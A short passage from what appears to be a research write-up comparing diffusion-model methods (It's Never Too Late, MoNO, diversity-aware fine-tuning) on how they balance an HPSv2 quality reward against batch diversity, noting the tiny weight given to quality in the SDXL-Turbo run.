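*It's Never Too Late* comes closest to optimising a strong quality reward and batch diversity together, but its quality term was weak. In the main SDXL-Turbo run, diversity had a weight of 150 and HPSv2 a weight of 3. The improvement in diversity added roughly 100 points to the objective, while the rise in HPSv2 added about 0.02, so HPSv2 served more as a safeguard than as a goal. MoNO has no quality term, and the diversity-aware fine-tuning described earlier changes the model's weights.

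The paper also doesn't report a run that optimises HPSv2 alone, so we can't tell how much the diversity term lowered the reward. A series of runs with the diversity weight raised from zero would show this.
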